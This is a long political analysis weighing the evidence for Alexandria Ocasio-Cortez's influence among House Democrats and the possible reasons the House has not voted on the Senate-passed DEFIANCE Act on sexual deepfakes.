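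Garcia acknowledges the bill's difficulties. The article's headline is a question about what is taking the House so long, and Garcia notes that the Senate also passed the bill in the previous Congress, but it died in the House. Garcia also mentions Elon Musk's renewed support for Republicans, but doesn't show that it affected the bill. Ocasio-Cortez told Garcia that she had spoken to Speaker Johnson and that it was "just about having those conversations".

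### Why the Senate vote is weak evidence

More than half of the senators who let the bill through were Republicans, and nothing suggests that the Democrats were influenced by Ocasio-Cortez's standing in the House. Durbin, who asked the Senate to pass the bill, said he did not know her well.

The dates are a bigger problem for the argument. The Senate first passed the bill on 23 July 2024, and less than five months later House Democrats rejected her for the Oversight post. Because the bill had already passed the Senate once before that defeat, her most public in the caucus, its passage can't by itself show that her standing rose afterwards.

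Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the bill had an 80% chance of passing the Senate if her standing among House Democrats had risen, and a 75% chance if it had not. Someone who thought a rise was 50% likely before the vote would then consider it about 52% likely. These numbers are invented, but the two chances were probably close because the Senate had already passed nearly the same text.

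Republicans controlled the Senate in 2026, unlike in 2024, and they let the bill through despite Ocasio-Cortez's association with it. But that is evidence about Republican senators rather than about her influence.

Garcia's best reply is that the article treats the bill as one sign among several, and that colleagues in both parties chose to work under her lead. This has some merit, since her current bill had 53 cosponsors by February 2026, while her 2024 bill drew 14 in that entire Congress. House members decide whether to cosponsor, so these counts bear on her position in the House more directly than the Senate vote does.

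The increase in cosponsors is limited evidence of Ocasio-Cortez's influence, because most of the new ones signed on during the Grok scandal or just after the Senate vote. Members who want deepfake victims to be able to sue also have good reason to support H.R. 3562 whoever leads it. The growing list does show that her leadership did not put these members off. That matters because moderates once avoided her, but it is a modest kind of influence.

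The reply therefore supports Garcia's conclusion better than it justifies citing the bill as evidence. The article's case for Ocasio-Cortez's influence among Democrats would be almost as strong without the DEFIANCE Act.

### Four kinds of influence

A member of Congress can be influential by winning posts, passing laws, helping candidates or shaping what her party says, and she can do any of these without the others. "Power broker" usually means someone who controls something others need, such as money, votes or an endorsement, so the term fits the help Ocasio-Cortez gives candidates better than her lawmaking.

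| Kind of influence | Garcia's evidence, January 2026 | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Winning posts | Lost the Oversight contest; joined Energy and Commerce | Did not run when the Oversight post reopened in 2025 |
| Passing laws | The DEFIANCE Act passed the Senate | No House vote; low effectiveness scores in her first two terms |
| Helping candidates | Endorsed Zohran Mamdani; raised money for Abigail Spanberger and Mary Peltola | Primary wins in 2026; events with five colleagues in competitive seats |
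| Shaping the message | Praise from Kamala Harris; a post by the party's X account | Large rallies; disputes with others on the left |

### Winning posts

The Oversight Committee investigates the executive branch. Its ranking member, the minority party's senior member, leads that party's questioning and often becomes chair if the party wins the House. Jamie Raskin gave up the post in December 2024 to become the top Democrat on the Judiciary Committee. Ocasio-Cortez, then 35, ran to replace him and called for younger party leaders. Her opponent, Gerry Connolly of Virginia, was 74 and had served on the committee for 16 years, according to ABC News' *Democrats pick Gerry Connolly for Oversight post, rejecting Ocasio-Cortez bid*.

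When House Democrats fill these posts, a steering panel recommends a candidate and then the whole caucus votes behind closed doors. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the panel backed Connolly by 34 to 27 and that the caucus chose him the next day, 17 December, by 131 to 84.

Garcia is right that Ocasio-Cortez faced powerful opponents. Connolly had the support of Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, who had clashed with Ocasio-Cortez, according to Bloomberg Government's *Connolly Defeats Ocasio-Cortez for Top House Oversight Job* (2024). But 39% of those voting wanted Ocasio-Cortez to lead a major committee at the end of her third term, so it is hard to say that the caucus "shunned" her. She would have won if 24 of Connolly's supporters had switched. She therefore started with more influence than Garcia's account implies, so any later increase was smaller.

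She won 44% of the vote on the steering panel, slightly more than her share in the full caucus. Party leaders and their appointees have more influence on the panel, so resistance to her seems to have extended well beyond them. Alternatively, the panel's recommendation may have persuaded some undecided members. The Washington Times reported that the recommendation gave Connolly momentum after some had thought Ocasio-Cortez was ahead.

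Connolly said his colleagues had looked for experience, a record and someone they could trust, according to CBS News' *Gerry Connolly defeats AOC to become top Democrat on Oversight Committee*. A winner would naturally describe the contest this way, but Connolly did have a much stronger legislative record than Ocasio-Cortez.

He held the post only briefly. He announced in April 2025 that he was stepping down and died the following month, aged 75, according to headlines collected by the Center for Effective Lawmaking, a research project of the University of Virginia and Vanderbilt University. The Independent mentions his death but not the choice of his successor. Ocasio-Cortez decided not to run again, saying that the caucus had not changed enough in its attitude to seniority. Democrats then picked Robert Garcia, a second-term Californian with less seniority than she had.

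That choice suggests that she may have misjudged her colleagues, or that they were more willing to promote a younger member than to promote her. Because she did not run, there is no second vote count to compare with the 84 votes she received in 2024. That comparison would have been the most direct test of whether her standing in the caucus had risen.

Garcia suggests that Ocasio-Cortez "might have won the long-term war" by joining the Energy and Commerce Committee, which deals with health care and energy. According to her office, she attended a hearing of one of its subcommittees on 17 December 2025, exactly a year after her defeat. Members compete hard for seats on this committee, and the party decides which Democrats get them, so her seat is better evidence of her standing among House Democrats than anything the Senate did.

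The timing, however, makes the committee seat weaker evidence that her influence was growing. She joined for the Congress that began 17 days after she lost to Connolly, and she could hardly have won over the caucus in that time. The seat may have been a consolation prize, or it may reflect the support she already had in December. It also gives her less authority than the Oversight post would have, because an ordinary minority member cannot set a committee's agenda or speak for her party on it.

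### Passing laws

The Center for Effective Lawmaking scores every member of Congress on the bills they sponsor. *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, by the Center's directors (Volden and Wiseman, 2025), describes how the score combines fifteen measures of how many bills a member sponsors, how far those bills get and how substantial they are.

The fifteen measures come from five stages and three grades of importance. The stages are introduction, action in committee, action after committee, passage by the chamber and enactment. A commemorative bill, such as one that names a post office, counts for 1 point at each stage it reaches, an ordinary substantive bill for 5, and a major one for 10. The Center works out each member's share of all the points at each stage and averages the five shares. It then multiplies by the number of members, so that the average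 score is 1:

Score = (N ÷ 5) × the sum, over the five stages, of (the member's points ÷ the House's total points)

N is the number of members. The formula can be used to estimate how much the DEFIANCE Act added to her score in the 2023–25 Congress, when her bill was introduced but went no further. The average House member sponsored nearly 23 bills. If all of those were ordinary substantive bills, one more introduced bill added about 1 ÷ (5 × 23), or slightly less than 0.01. The Senate's approval in July 2024 counted toward Durbin's score because the bill it passed was his.

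She would gain more if the proposal became law. Since the 2021–23 Congress, the Center has also given sponsors credit when large parts of their bills become law as part of another member's bill. If the House passed Durbin's bill and the president signed it, her matching bill would probably qualify.

| Congress | Ocasio-Cortez | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–21 | 230th of 240 House Democrats | Rashida Tlaib 92nd; Nancy Pelosi 237th |
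| 2021–23 | 0.739 | House average 1.0; Connolly 7.142 |
| 2023–25 | Outside the Democratic top ten, so no higher than 1.51 | Average for House Democrats 0.55; Connolly 1.073 |

In her first term, Ocasio-Cortez introduced 21 substantive bills, and none received even committee action, according to the Washington Examiner's *AOC and Pelosi rank among least effective Democrats in Congress*. Alan Wiseman, one of the Center's directors, said she had clearly tried to move her agenda but was less successful than some other new members at getting people to pay attention to it. Her second-term score, reported in the Washington Examiner's *Who are the congressional slackers?*, was closer to the average. Connolly had the highest score of any House Democrat in that Congress, nearly ten times hers.

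She did lead House Democrats in one policy area, energy, in 2023–25. Volden and Wiseman (2025), in *Highlights from the New 118th Congress Interest & Legislative Effectiveness Scores*, gave her 5.3, more than five times the House average. But this was the second-lowest of the top Democratic scores in the 21 policy areas, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired Energy and Commerce, scored 33.9 on energy. The scores in each area add up to 448, the number of members who proposed bills, so Ocasio-Cortez accounted for about 1.2% of the House's lawmaking on energy. Volden and Wiseman also warn that a member can score highly on an issue because nobody did much about it.

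Her scores were low partly because her party was in the minority in 2023–25. Her politics may also have held her back. The Independent's report on the 2019–21 scores said that lawmaking favours centrists and blamed the "uncompromising legislative approach" of the Squad, the group of left-wing congresswomen that included Ocasio-Cortez and Tlaib. But Tlaib, who is at least as far to the left, finished in the top half, and President Trump signed one of her bills into law. In 2023–25, seven of the ten highest-scoring House Democrats were to the left of their party's median member.

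Even in the minority, one of those seven, Joaquin Castro of Texas, got substantial parts of ten of his 30 bills into other laws, though none of the 30 became law on its own. He finished first among House Democrats with a score of 4.700. Durbin tried the same route for the DEFIANCE Act when he offered it as an amendment to the defence bill.

The scores are a seriously limited measure of influence because they count only what happens to a member's own bills. Pelosi scored 0.101 in 2021–23, while she was Speaker and could decide which bills the House voted on. Jim Jordan, who now chairs the committee that has H.R. 3562, scored 0.009. A member with a low score can still be powerful, but she hasn't turned whatever power she has into laws under her own name, which is the kind of success that "AOC's bill" in The Independent's headline implies.

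No score yet covers the period after her Oversight defeat. The Center published its 2023–25 scores in March 2025, so the next set should appear in early 2027. The scores so far are consistent with slow improvement from a very low start, but they can't confirm the rise Garcia describes.

Her other work suggests that she has sought Republican partners beyond the DEFIANCE Act. She is an original cosponsor of the bipartisan Restore Trust in Congress Act, which would ban members of Congress from trading stocks. On 12 January 2026, the day before the Senate passed the deepfake bill, she and two colleagues responded to a different stock-trading proposal that House Republican leaders supported, according to her office. She has helped to build a bipartisan group on both subjects, but the majority's leaders still control what reaches the floor.

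### Helping candidates

Garcia's best evidence comes from elections. The article says Ocasio-Cortez's endorsement of Zohran Mamdani, a fellow democratic socialist, "played a major role" in his victory in the June 2025 Democratic primary for mayor of New York City. Her campaign, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for Congress, makes a similar claim in a memo to allies, *How AOC Wins in 2026* (2026), and points out that Mamdani gained ten points in Emerson College's polling between May and June.

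She endorsed Mamdani in June, so the timing is consistent with her having helped him. But a primary campaign is at its busiest in the last few weeks, when candidates debate, advertise and collect other endorsements, and two polls cannot separate these effects. She very probably helped him, particularly with left-wing voters who had not settled on a candidate, but it is unclear how much. His victory is also better evidence of her influence on New York voters than on House Democrats, whose leader, Hakeem Jeffries, did not endorse Mamdani until late October.

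Her fundraising for Abigail Spanberger and Mary Peltola is a better sign that moderates had become comfortable with her. Spanberger, who ran for governor of Virginia in 2025, had told House Democrats after the 2020 election that they should never use the word "socialism" again. Peltola, who was running for the Senate in Alaska, needed support from voters well to the right of Ocasio-Cortez. Garcia doesn't say how much Ocasio-Cortez raised for them or whether their campaigns asked for it. Both women had left the House by January 2025, so their goodwill could not directly help her inside the caucus.

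Garcia's examples lacked a link to the caucus, but one emerged in the autumn of 2026. In the last weeks of the midterm campaign, Ocasio-Cortez appeared with Josh Riley and Pat Ryan of New York, Emilia Sykes of Ohio, Steven Horsford of Nevada and Eugene Vindman of Virginia, all "frontline" House Democrats defending competitive seats. These five members had the most to lose if she alienated swing voters, so I think their willingness to campaign with her is far stronger evidence of her standing than the Senate vote.

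The locations were chosen carefully, though. Riley's event was in Ithaca and Sykes's was in Kent, both college towns where Ocasio-Cortez could bring out young voters at little risk.

Her campaign says that she moved more than $3 million to Democrats during the 2026 elections, including over $1 million for Black Democrats in six states. Spread over many campaigns, that is useful without being decisive, since a single competitive House race can cost more. The memo also describes four primaries in which she backed the winner:

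| Contest | Position before she endorsed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania's 3rd district | Chris Rabb second, with 23% | Rabb won by 15 points, with 44% |
| Montana's 1st district | Sam Forstag 20 points behind | Forstag won by 4 points |
| California's 22nd district | The party's House campaign committee backed a rival | Randy Villegas finished 6 points ahead |
| US Senate, Michigan | Abdul El-Sayed faced heavy outside spending | El-Sayed won |

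The campaign supplied these figures and chose which contests to describe. The memo names three other candidates she supported in primaries, Analilia Mejía, Adam Hamawy and Ruwa Romman, without giving their results. It attributes Rabb's starting position to private polling and gives no source for Forstag's. Candidates who are behind in the spring may also rise without help, as voters begin to pay attention.

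According to the memo, all six challengers she endorsed in New York's state primaries also won. That record would be remarkable if they had all been long shots, but if she picked candidates who each already had an 80% chance, all six would win about a quarter of the time. Without knowing how strong they were beforehand, we can't separate her skill at helping candidates from her skill at choosing them. Both are useful to a power broker, since a reputation for backing winners makes the next endorsement more valuable.

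The California result reveals the most about her place in the party. She supported a candidate who beat the one backed by the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the House Democrats' campaign organisation. She could evidently compete with the party's own organisation, but that power is different from influence within it, and colleagues who backed the loser may not have welcomed her success.

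The memo also covers her autumn campaigning, but it is dated 3 November, the day of the general election, so it gives results only for primaries. Winning the primary in Rabb's district nearly guarantees a seat, since the district is, according to the memo, widely seen as the most Democratic in the country. A primary win offers no such assurance in Montana's 1st or California's 22nd, which Republicans held.

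Her allies' primary wins could change the caucus. In July, Salon's *The progressive “Squad” is about to get a lot bigger in Congress* (2026) predicted a larger left-wing group, and by December Moore's *How AOC's rise could offer a roadmap for a new generation* (2026) was presenting Ocasio-Cortez's career as a possible model for incoming lawmakers from the Democratic Socialists of America. More allies would mean more votes for her in a future contest. She lost to Connolly by 47 votes, and each ally who replaced one of his supporters would narrow that gap by two. If nobody else changed sides, she would need 24 replacements to win, which is a lot for one election.

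The socialists' gains also have a drawback for Ocasio-Cortez. Caruso (2026) pointed out in *How socialists would shape a new Democratic majority* that socialists won some of their new seats by defeating sitting Democrats. A Democrat who fears a primary challenge might seek her friendship as protection, which would give her influence without much goodwill. Or they might resent her as the best-known member of the movement behind the challengers, which could lose her votes in a secret ballot.

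Her endorsements may also serve her own plans. ABC News' *How AOC and Ro Khanna’s midterm endorsements could influence the Democratic Party* (2026) treated them as a guide to the coalition she might seek in 2028. That motive wouldn't make her help less valuable to the candidates, but it would give her reasons to travel to Michigan or Nevada that had nothing to do with the House.

### Shaping the party's message

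One of Garcia's two examples of Ocasio-Cortez's reach as a messenger is that Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic presidential nominee, praised her in the memoir *107 Days*. Garcia doesn't quote the passage or say what Harris praised. Praise from a former nominee suggests that the party's mainstream accepts Ocasio-Cortez, but it is weak evidence that Democrats follow her.

The other, more specific example began on Monday 12 January, when Ocasio-Cortez told The Independent that cuts to people's health care were paying for the Trump administration's immigration crackdown. By Tuesday, the Democratic National Committee had circulated her answer on X. The national party evidently thought she had put the point well. But Democrats had spent much of the previous autumn attacking Republicans over health care, so she may have expressed the party's message more sharply without changing it. The committee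 is also separate from the House caucus, and one post is a small sample.

Her rallies are better evidence of an independent following. In March 2025, after some Senate Democrats helped a Republican spending bill pass, she and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont began a national tour called Fighting Oligarchy. Her campaign says she spoke in person to more than 235,000 people over the election cycle. It also cites a Politico survey of Democrats in which she ranked among the most valued campaigners, just behind Joe Biden and ahead of Pete Buttigieg, the former transportation secretary.

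According to the memo, Ocasio-Cortez went on tour to take her message directly to the people after her bid for the Oversight post failed. This complicates Garcia's story because it suggests that she became more prominent by going around the caucus that had turned her down. The rallies presented the party's future as a choice between "fighters and folders", which was partly a criticism of other Democrats. A large audience for that message could make her colleagues take her more seriously, but it doesn't show that they agreed with her.

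By the end of 2026 she seemed to be trying to turn that following into alliances. Political Wire's *AOC Wants the Left to Evolve* (2026) cites a New York Times report that she was working with people across the political spectrum instead of attacking other Democrats. In private she had urged fellow democratic socialists to build a "culture of welcoming" rather than one of "intimidation". She also endorsed Kathy Hochul, New York's moderate governor, and held rallies for her. The DEFIANCE Act fits this approach because she wrote nothing into it that a Republican cosponsor would find hard to defend.

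Some on her own side dislike the change. The Times noted that she had sometimes failed the left's purity tests on issues such as the war in Gaza. The Ink's *THE RISE OF AOC* recounts how her remark in a television interview that "Woke 1 was crazy" set off a fierce argument over whether she was right to distance herself from the left's excesses. This also matters for her influence among moderates, who want her help largely because she can fill a hall and raise small donations. She depends on left-wing activists for much of both.

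## Why the House has not voted

Speaker Mike Johnson could have brought the Senate's bill to a vote in almost any week since January. He says he supports it, and no House member has publicly opposed it. In July, four people working on the bill told Politico that Republican leaders were holding it back because they didn't want Ocasio-Cortez to have a success. That is probably part of the reason, but no leader has confirmed it, and leaders who simply had little interest in the bill would have acted much the same way.

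### The routes to a vote

The Senate-passed bill, S. 1837, is at the House desk, while Ocasio-Cortez's own bill, H.R. 3562, is in the Judiciary Committee. Some routes to the floor are open only to bills in committee.

| Route | Which bill | What it takes | Who can start it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of the rules | Either | Two-thirds of those voting | The Speaker |
| Special rule | Either | A majority to adopt the rule, then a majority for the bill | The Rules Committee, which the Speaker in practice controls |
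| Committee approval | H.R. 3562 | A majority of the Judiciary Committee, then a floor vote | Jim Jordan, its chair |
| Discharge petition | H.R. 3562 | 218 signatures, then a majority on the floor | Any member |
| Consensus Calendar | H.R. 3562 | 290 cosponsors, then a floor vote | Ocasio-Cortez, as sponsor |

House leaders normally use suspension of the rules for bills with wide support. The procedure limits debate to 40 minutes and bars floor amendments, according to Yeas & Nays' vote-tracking page *Officer John Barnes and Chief Michael Ansbro Public Safety Officers’ Benefit Program* (2026). If the House passed S. 1837 this way, the bill would go straight to President Trump.

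The DEFIANCE Act could probably win a two-thirds majority. On 1 December the House had 218 Republicans, 214 Democrats and one independent, according to the vote tally in Incumbent's *Epstein Files Transparency Act II* (2026). If all 433 members voted, the bill would need 289 votes. With every Democrat in favour, it would need 75 of the other 219 members, or about one in three. It had 26 Republican cosponsors in February.

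A special rule is a resolution that sets the terms for debating a particular bill. It would lower the threshold for passing the bill to a simple majority, but the House would have to adopt the rule first. The minority party usually votes against the majority's rules regardless of the bill, so a few Republicans can defeat a rule by breaking with their party.

A discharge petition lets members take a bill away from a committee that has had it for 30 legislative days, meaning days when the House formally meets. H.R. 3562 passed that point long ago. If all 214 Democrats signed, they would need only four Republicans to reach 218 signatures. The same combination forced the November 2025 vote on the Epstein files, and one of those four Republicans, Nancy Mace, cosponsors the DEFIANCE Act.

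Signing a petition defies the party's leaders, though, and in January the sponsors still hoped to persuade them. Ocasio-Cortez and Laurel Lee said then that their talks with House leaders were making progress, Mollenkamp reported. A petition would have put those talks at risk. It is probably too late for one now, because a petition has to wait seven legislative days after the last signature, and H.R. 3562 would then still have to pass the Senate.

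The House created the Consensus Calendar in 2019 for popular bills that committees had not acted on. H.R. 3562 has about 65 of the 290 cosponsors it needs to qualify. Adding cosponsors in bipartisan pairs made the bill look bipartisan, but if the sponsors kept doing so, they would need about 145 Republicans, or two-thirds of the party's House members, which makes this route almost impossible.

### Is the committee a real barrier?

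The Judiciary Committee can hold up only H.R. 3562. Johnson could schedule the Senate's bill without Jordan's permission. He could even take up H.R. 3562, because the House can suspend its rules to pass a bill that is still in committee.

Jordan's influence comes more from custom than from the rules. Leaders usually wait for a bill's committee chair to ask for a vote, partly because they need the chairs' help with other business. Jordan also has a following among conservative members and ran for Speaker in October 2023, shortly before Johnson won the job. Overruling him to help a bill that most people associate with a Democrat would hurt Johnson politically, though probably only a little if Jordan had no strong objection.

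Jordan has not given a reason for the delay. In July he called the DEFIANCE Act a "very important piece of legislation" and said, "We're talking to Laurel about it," according to Raw Story. But he acknowledged that no committee action was planned and gave no timeline. The House bill, H.R. 3562, had been in his committee for 14 months by then.

Speaker Johnson was also supportive but vague. Garcia reported in January, in *Paris Hilton joins forces with AOC to push for new law*, that the bill already had his support. On 21 July Johnson told reporters that he still supported it but was unsure of its status in committee, according to Wheeler's *Republicans Love This AOC-Led Bill, But They Don’t Want To Pass It* in The Daily Wire, a conservative news site.

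This was an odd answer, since the version he could most easily pass had been at the House's desk for six months, not in a committee. He may have been thinking only of H.R. 3562, or he may have mentioned the committee to avoid naming a date. Earlier that month, Ocasio-Cortez had made it easier for him to cite the committee by telling a reporter to "ask Jim Jordan".

### What Politico's sources said

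Politico published its report on 23 July, two days after Johnson's remarks. Four people working closely on the legislation told its reporter, Will Steakin, that Republican leaders were "scuttling" the bill rather than "handing AOC a major legislative victory", according to Raw Story's account.

One of the four, who thought the bill was otherwise ready to pass, said the leaders were "unwilling to give AOC a win" and "don't want her to have this". A second said the delay was depriving many people of a chance to repair their lives, just to stop one member of Congress from passing a bill.

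The two accounts of the report differ on who was responsible. Raw Story attributes the decision to House Republican leaders, while Wheeler writes more cautiously that "some Republicans" worried about giving Ocasio-Cortez a political victory. Only leaders control the schedule, so ordinary members' worries would matter much less. Raw Story is probably more reliable on this point because it quotes more of the original report, including the word "scuttling". But its headline calls Republicans "terrified", which goes further than anyone it quotes.

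Unnamed sources can be good ones for a story like this. Someone who works on a bill every week is likely to hear why it isn't moving, and an aide who publicly accused the Speaker could lose their job. Steakin presumably knew who the four sources were and thought they were in a position to know.

But all four seem to have wanted the bill to pass, and accusing the leaders of pettiness was a way to pressure them. Neither of the two people quoted describes a conversation in which a leader gave this reason. They may have inferred it from months of friendly words and no action. The four may also have heard it from the same person, in which case their agreement is little extra evidence.

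The report is therefore good evidence that people close to the bill believed the leaders were blocking it to deny her credit, but weaker evidence that the leaders had this motive. Confirmation from a leadership aide, or a message from a leader's office giving this reason, would be much stronger evidence.

Lee's comments are the closest a named Republican has come to supporting this explanation. She told Politico that she had "growing concern" about the delay, and that she did not think "that should be a barrier" to a vote. In context, "that" seems to mean Ocasio-Cortez's role. If so, Lee treated the explanation as a real possibility rather than dismissing it. Because she had reasons to protect her own party's leaders, her remark is stronger evidence than a similar one from a Democrat would be. However, she did not say that anyone had told her Ocasio-Cortez's role was the reason for the delay.

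If leaders only wanted to keep Ocasio-Cortez from getting the formal credit, they could still have passed the Senate version, S. 1837, which is Dick Durbin's bill and doesn't have her name on it. They could also have asked Lee to introduce a copy of H.R. 3562 under Lee's name. The majority party sometimes takes over popular proposals this way.

The most likely reply is that formal credit did not matter, because newspapers had been calling it AOC's bill for months and she would have been at the centre of the coverage whoever's name came first. That is plausible, but it would mean that the leaders were worried more about publicity than about her legislative record.

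### Ocasio-Cortez's own account

On 30 July, a week after Politico's report, Ocasio-Cortez discussed the bill on *The Majority Report With Sam Seder*, a left-wing talk show. She said this was "not the first time that we've encountered that roadblock". According to DeFrank, she said some of her bills had won unanimous approval in committee, and people on her team had then heard, "This can't move because it has her name on it."

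Her account is more specific than anything Politico's sources said, because it describes actual conversations. But she was repeating what others had told her staff, and she did not name them. The conversations also seem to have been about other bills, since H.R. 3562 has never had a committee vote and so can't be one of those that passed committee unanimously. She presented the earlier cases as a pattern and the DEFIANCE Act as the latest example.

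She said the same thing had happened under both Republican and Democratic majorities. Including her own party makes her account more credible in one way, since a member who only wanted to attack Republicans would have left Democrats out. But it also weakens the idea that the presidential race was the main cause, because if Democratic leaders stopped her bills too, they were probably not trying to keep their own party from winning the presidency.

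She gave a broader explanation, arguing that the political establishment had "a lot invested" in making a popular movement look ineffective, and that Republicans were especially anxious to do so now because they were vulnerable. She then appealed directly to Johnson, saying that Congress should not let sexual abusers "run amok because you just don't like a girl". She added that Republicans were "capable of being better" on this issue.

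Her tone had changed a great deal since January, when she called her talks with Johnson encouraging. A public accusation can embarrass leaders into acting, but it also makes a vote look like giving in to her. She may have decided that private talks had failed.

She also stood to gain from a blocked bill, which gave her a simple story to tell against Republicans in an election year. Her account may still be true, but if the leaders were trying to hurt her, blocking the bill was a doubtful way to do it.

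### Why credit for the bill might matter

Ocasio-Cortez told Politico in the same week that she was "not ruling out" a run for president in 2028. A few days earlier, the University of New Hampshire's Granite State Poll had given her 22% of the state's Democratic vote, ahead of Pete Buttigieg at 21% and Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona at 9%, according to Wheeler. New Hampshire traditionally holds one of the first presidential primaries. She responded to the poll by saying "polls are polls".

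A one-point lead is well within the usual margin of error for a state primary poll, so she and Buttigieg were effectively tied. The poll also covered only one state, well over a year before anyone could vote. But it gave Republicans a reason to take her seriously as an opponent. Raw Story reported that Dace Potas, a conservative columnist for USA Today, warned the same week that Ocasio-Cortez had "a legitimate shot" at the nomination and that conservatives should see her as a serious threat.

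By early December the poll was more than four months old and predated the midterm elections. Ocasio-Cortez had spent the autumn campaigning for other Democrats in several states. This could help her run for president or gain allies in a larger House caucus, so it is weak evidence of whether she will run.

A signed law would help her more than it would help most candidates. Critics have long pointed out that few of her bills advance, and the DEFIANCE Act would let her answer them with a popular law she passed with Republicans. Politico suggested that it would "look splashy" on a presidential résumé and strengthen her reputation for toughness on big technology companies.

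The first half of that is more convincing than the second. The bill puts no new duties on platforms, and both Microsoft and OpenAI endorse it, so it would be an odd choice if she wanted to campaign as a fierce opponent of the technology industry.

The dates also limit how much the presidential race can explain. The DEFIANCE Act had been waiting for half a year when the July poll of New Hampshire came out, and the House under Johnson had already let the first Senate-passed version lapse in 2024. The poll may have made leaders less willing to help her, but it can't have caused the first months of delay. A more general reluctance to give her a success could have, because she was a favourite Republican target long before the poll.

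### A faster bill on the same subject

The history of the TAKE IT DOWN Act suggests the House can move quickly on deepfakes when its leaders want it to. That bill also passed the Senate unanimously, in February 2025. Soon afterwards, Senator Ted Cruz and Representative Maria Elvira Salazar, a Florida Republican, held a roundtable for it with Melania Trump. Johnson and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise of Louisiana, attended, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House Leaders Pledge to Advance ‘Take It Down’ Act*. The House passed the bill 409 to 2 in April, under suspension of the rules.

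That took about ten weeks. The DEFIANCE Act has now waited almost eleven months, under the same Speaker and the same Republican majority.

The difference is not all due to Ocasio-Cortez. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had Republicans leading it in both chambers and the first lady campaigning for it, and almost any bill would look slow by comparison. It also created a crime, which Republicans tend to prefer to a new kind of lawsuit. After passing it, leaders may have felt that they had dealt with deepfakes. Still, the comparison shows that neither the subject nor the House's procedures made a long delay unavoidable.

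### A crowded and disrupted calendar

House Republicans had a chaotic summer. Shortly before the Fourth of July recess, a procedural vote to open debate on the annual defence bill failed 198 to 224, according to Democracy Docket's *MAGA hardliners launch latest failed push to pass SAVE America Act*. Fourteen conservative Republicans joined the Democrats because they wanted a stronger promise on the SAVE America Act, a strict voter ID bill that Trump had made a priority.

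The defeat derailed the week's agenda, and members left early. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described it as the second time in two weeks that the House had "simply given up". Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, told the paper that many of his colleagues "have forgotten how to govern".

The trouble continued after the recess. On 16 July the Speaker pulled a veterans bill because rebels were trying to block its cuts to disability payments for tinnitus and sleep apnoea (Green, 2026, *House GOP leadership pulls VA bill amid House floor turmoil*). Anna Paulina Luna, who led the revolt over the defence bill, is a cosponsor of the DEFIANCE Act, but that evidently didn't stop her from leaving the House less time for other bills.

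The lost days left less time for every bill and probably made a July vote less likely, but they are a poor explanation for the whole delay. The House could have considered the bill under suspension of the rules, with at most 40 minutes of debate. That procedure needs no special rule, so the rebels could not have stopped the bill as they stopped the defence bill.

House leaders did not describe 2026 as a lost year. On 27 July, four days after Politico's report, *Scalise's Summer Update* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Steve Scalise, listed what House Republicans had passed in the first half of the year, including the SAVE America Act and measures on border security. A list like this leaves out the failures, but it shows that the House was still passing bills its leaders cared about.

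The House also had time to vote on the bill after the election. On 1 December it passed a second bill on the Epstein files under suspension of the rules, by 419 votes to 4, according to Incumbent. That was the 333rd roll call of the year, so the House could have held one on the DEFIANCE Act. This suggests that leaders gave the bill a low priority or did not want it to pass.

### Doubts about the text

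Some Republicans may have real doubts about the bill. Senator Cynthia Lummis thought the 2024 version was too broad, and the right to sue someone who makes a deepfake but shows it to nobody could still face a First Amendment challenge. Jordan has spent years investigating what he regards as government pressure on platforms to censor speech, so he might well want to examine this bill. His remark about talking to Lee is also consistent with a negotiation over the wording.

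If there was a negotiation, neither of them said what it was about. A chair with a specific objection can hold a hearing or propose an amendment, but Jordan had done neither by July. Johnson mentioned no problem with the text when he repeated his support.

The vote on the TAKE IT DOWN Act is evidence against this explanation too. Free-speech groups were more worried about that law than about the DEFIANCE Act, but only two House members voted against it. Some Republicans may worry about lawsuits, which is a different concern from censorship. But members with minor doubts could vote no, and the DEFIANCE Act has enough support to pass anyway.

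Any House amendment to S. 1837, even a good one, would now send the bill back to the Senate, where one objection could stop it from passing quickly. Leaders who wanted to improve the text and still see it become law should have raised their concerns in the spring.

### Elon Musk's possible role

In January, Garcia pointed to Elon Musk's renewed support for Republicans as a possible complication. Musk owns X and controls the company behind Grok. He had also spent heavily on Republican campaigns, so party leaders had a reason to avoid annoying him before the midterms.

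His company may also have more to lose than most, because Section 230 might not protect a company whose own tool generates the image. Victims would still find such a case hard to win, but a cautious lawyer might prefer that the bill not pass.

However, Senate Republicans also wanted Musk's support, and they let the bill through at the height of the Grok scandal, when his interest in stopping it should have been strongest. Politico's four sources, who had no obvious reason to shield Musk, blamed the leaders' attitude to Ocasio-Cortez. In January, Ocasio-Cortez had also played down resistance from technology companies.

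The House still did not vote in the month after the midterm campaign ended, when Republicans needed his money less urgently. A month is too short to prove much, and he could still matter for 2028. But nothing beyond his general interest connects him to the delay, so this is the weakest of the main explanations.

### Neglect without a plot

The delay may not need a special explanation. Most bills fail, including many that one chamber has passed, and a majority's leaders have little reason to spend time on a proposal that the public links to the other party. Johnson could sincerely support the DEFIANCE Act and still rank it below many other Republican priorities. The bill also lost a powerful Republican advocate when Lindsey Graham died on 11 July, less than two weeks before Politico's report.

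Neglect explains the first months of delay well, but it is a less convincing explanation for the later months, when people kept reminding House leaders about the bill. By late July, the sponsors had held a press conference with a celebrity, reporters had asked both Johnson and Jordan about the delay, and Lee had complained publicly. A vote under suspension would have quickly ended the bad publicity.

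The House has probably not voted because of both neglect and reluctance to help Ocasio-Cortez. Leaders might have made the small effort needed to pass a similar bill from a less famous Democrat. This one could have stalled without a plan to sabotage it, because nobody on their side was eager to give her a signing ceremony. That would explain the friendly statements, the lack of any stated objection and what the people working on the bill believed.

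### The push in November 2026

On 17 November, two weeks after the midterms, Paris Hilton and Ocasio-Cortez held a news conference outside the Capitol to demand a House vote, as a photograph by Williams (2026) in *Capitol Lens* shows. Lee joined them. Hilton reminded the audience that she had stood there ten months earlier and asked Congress to act. "The laws aren't protecting us," she said, according to CBS News.

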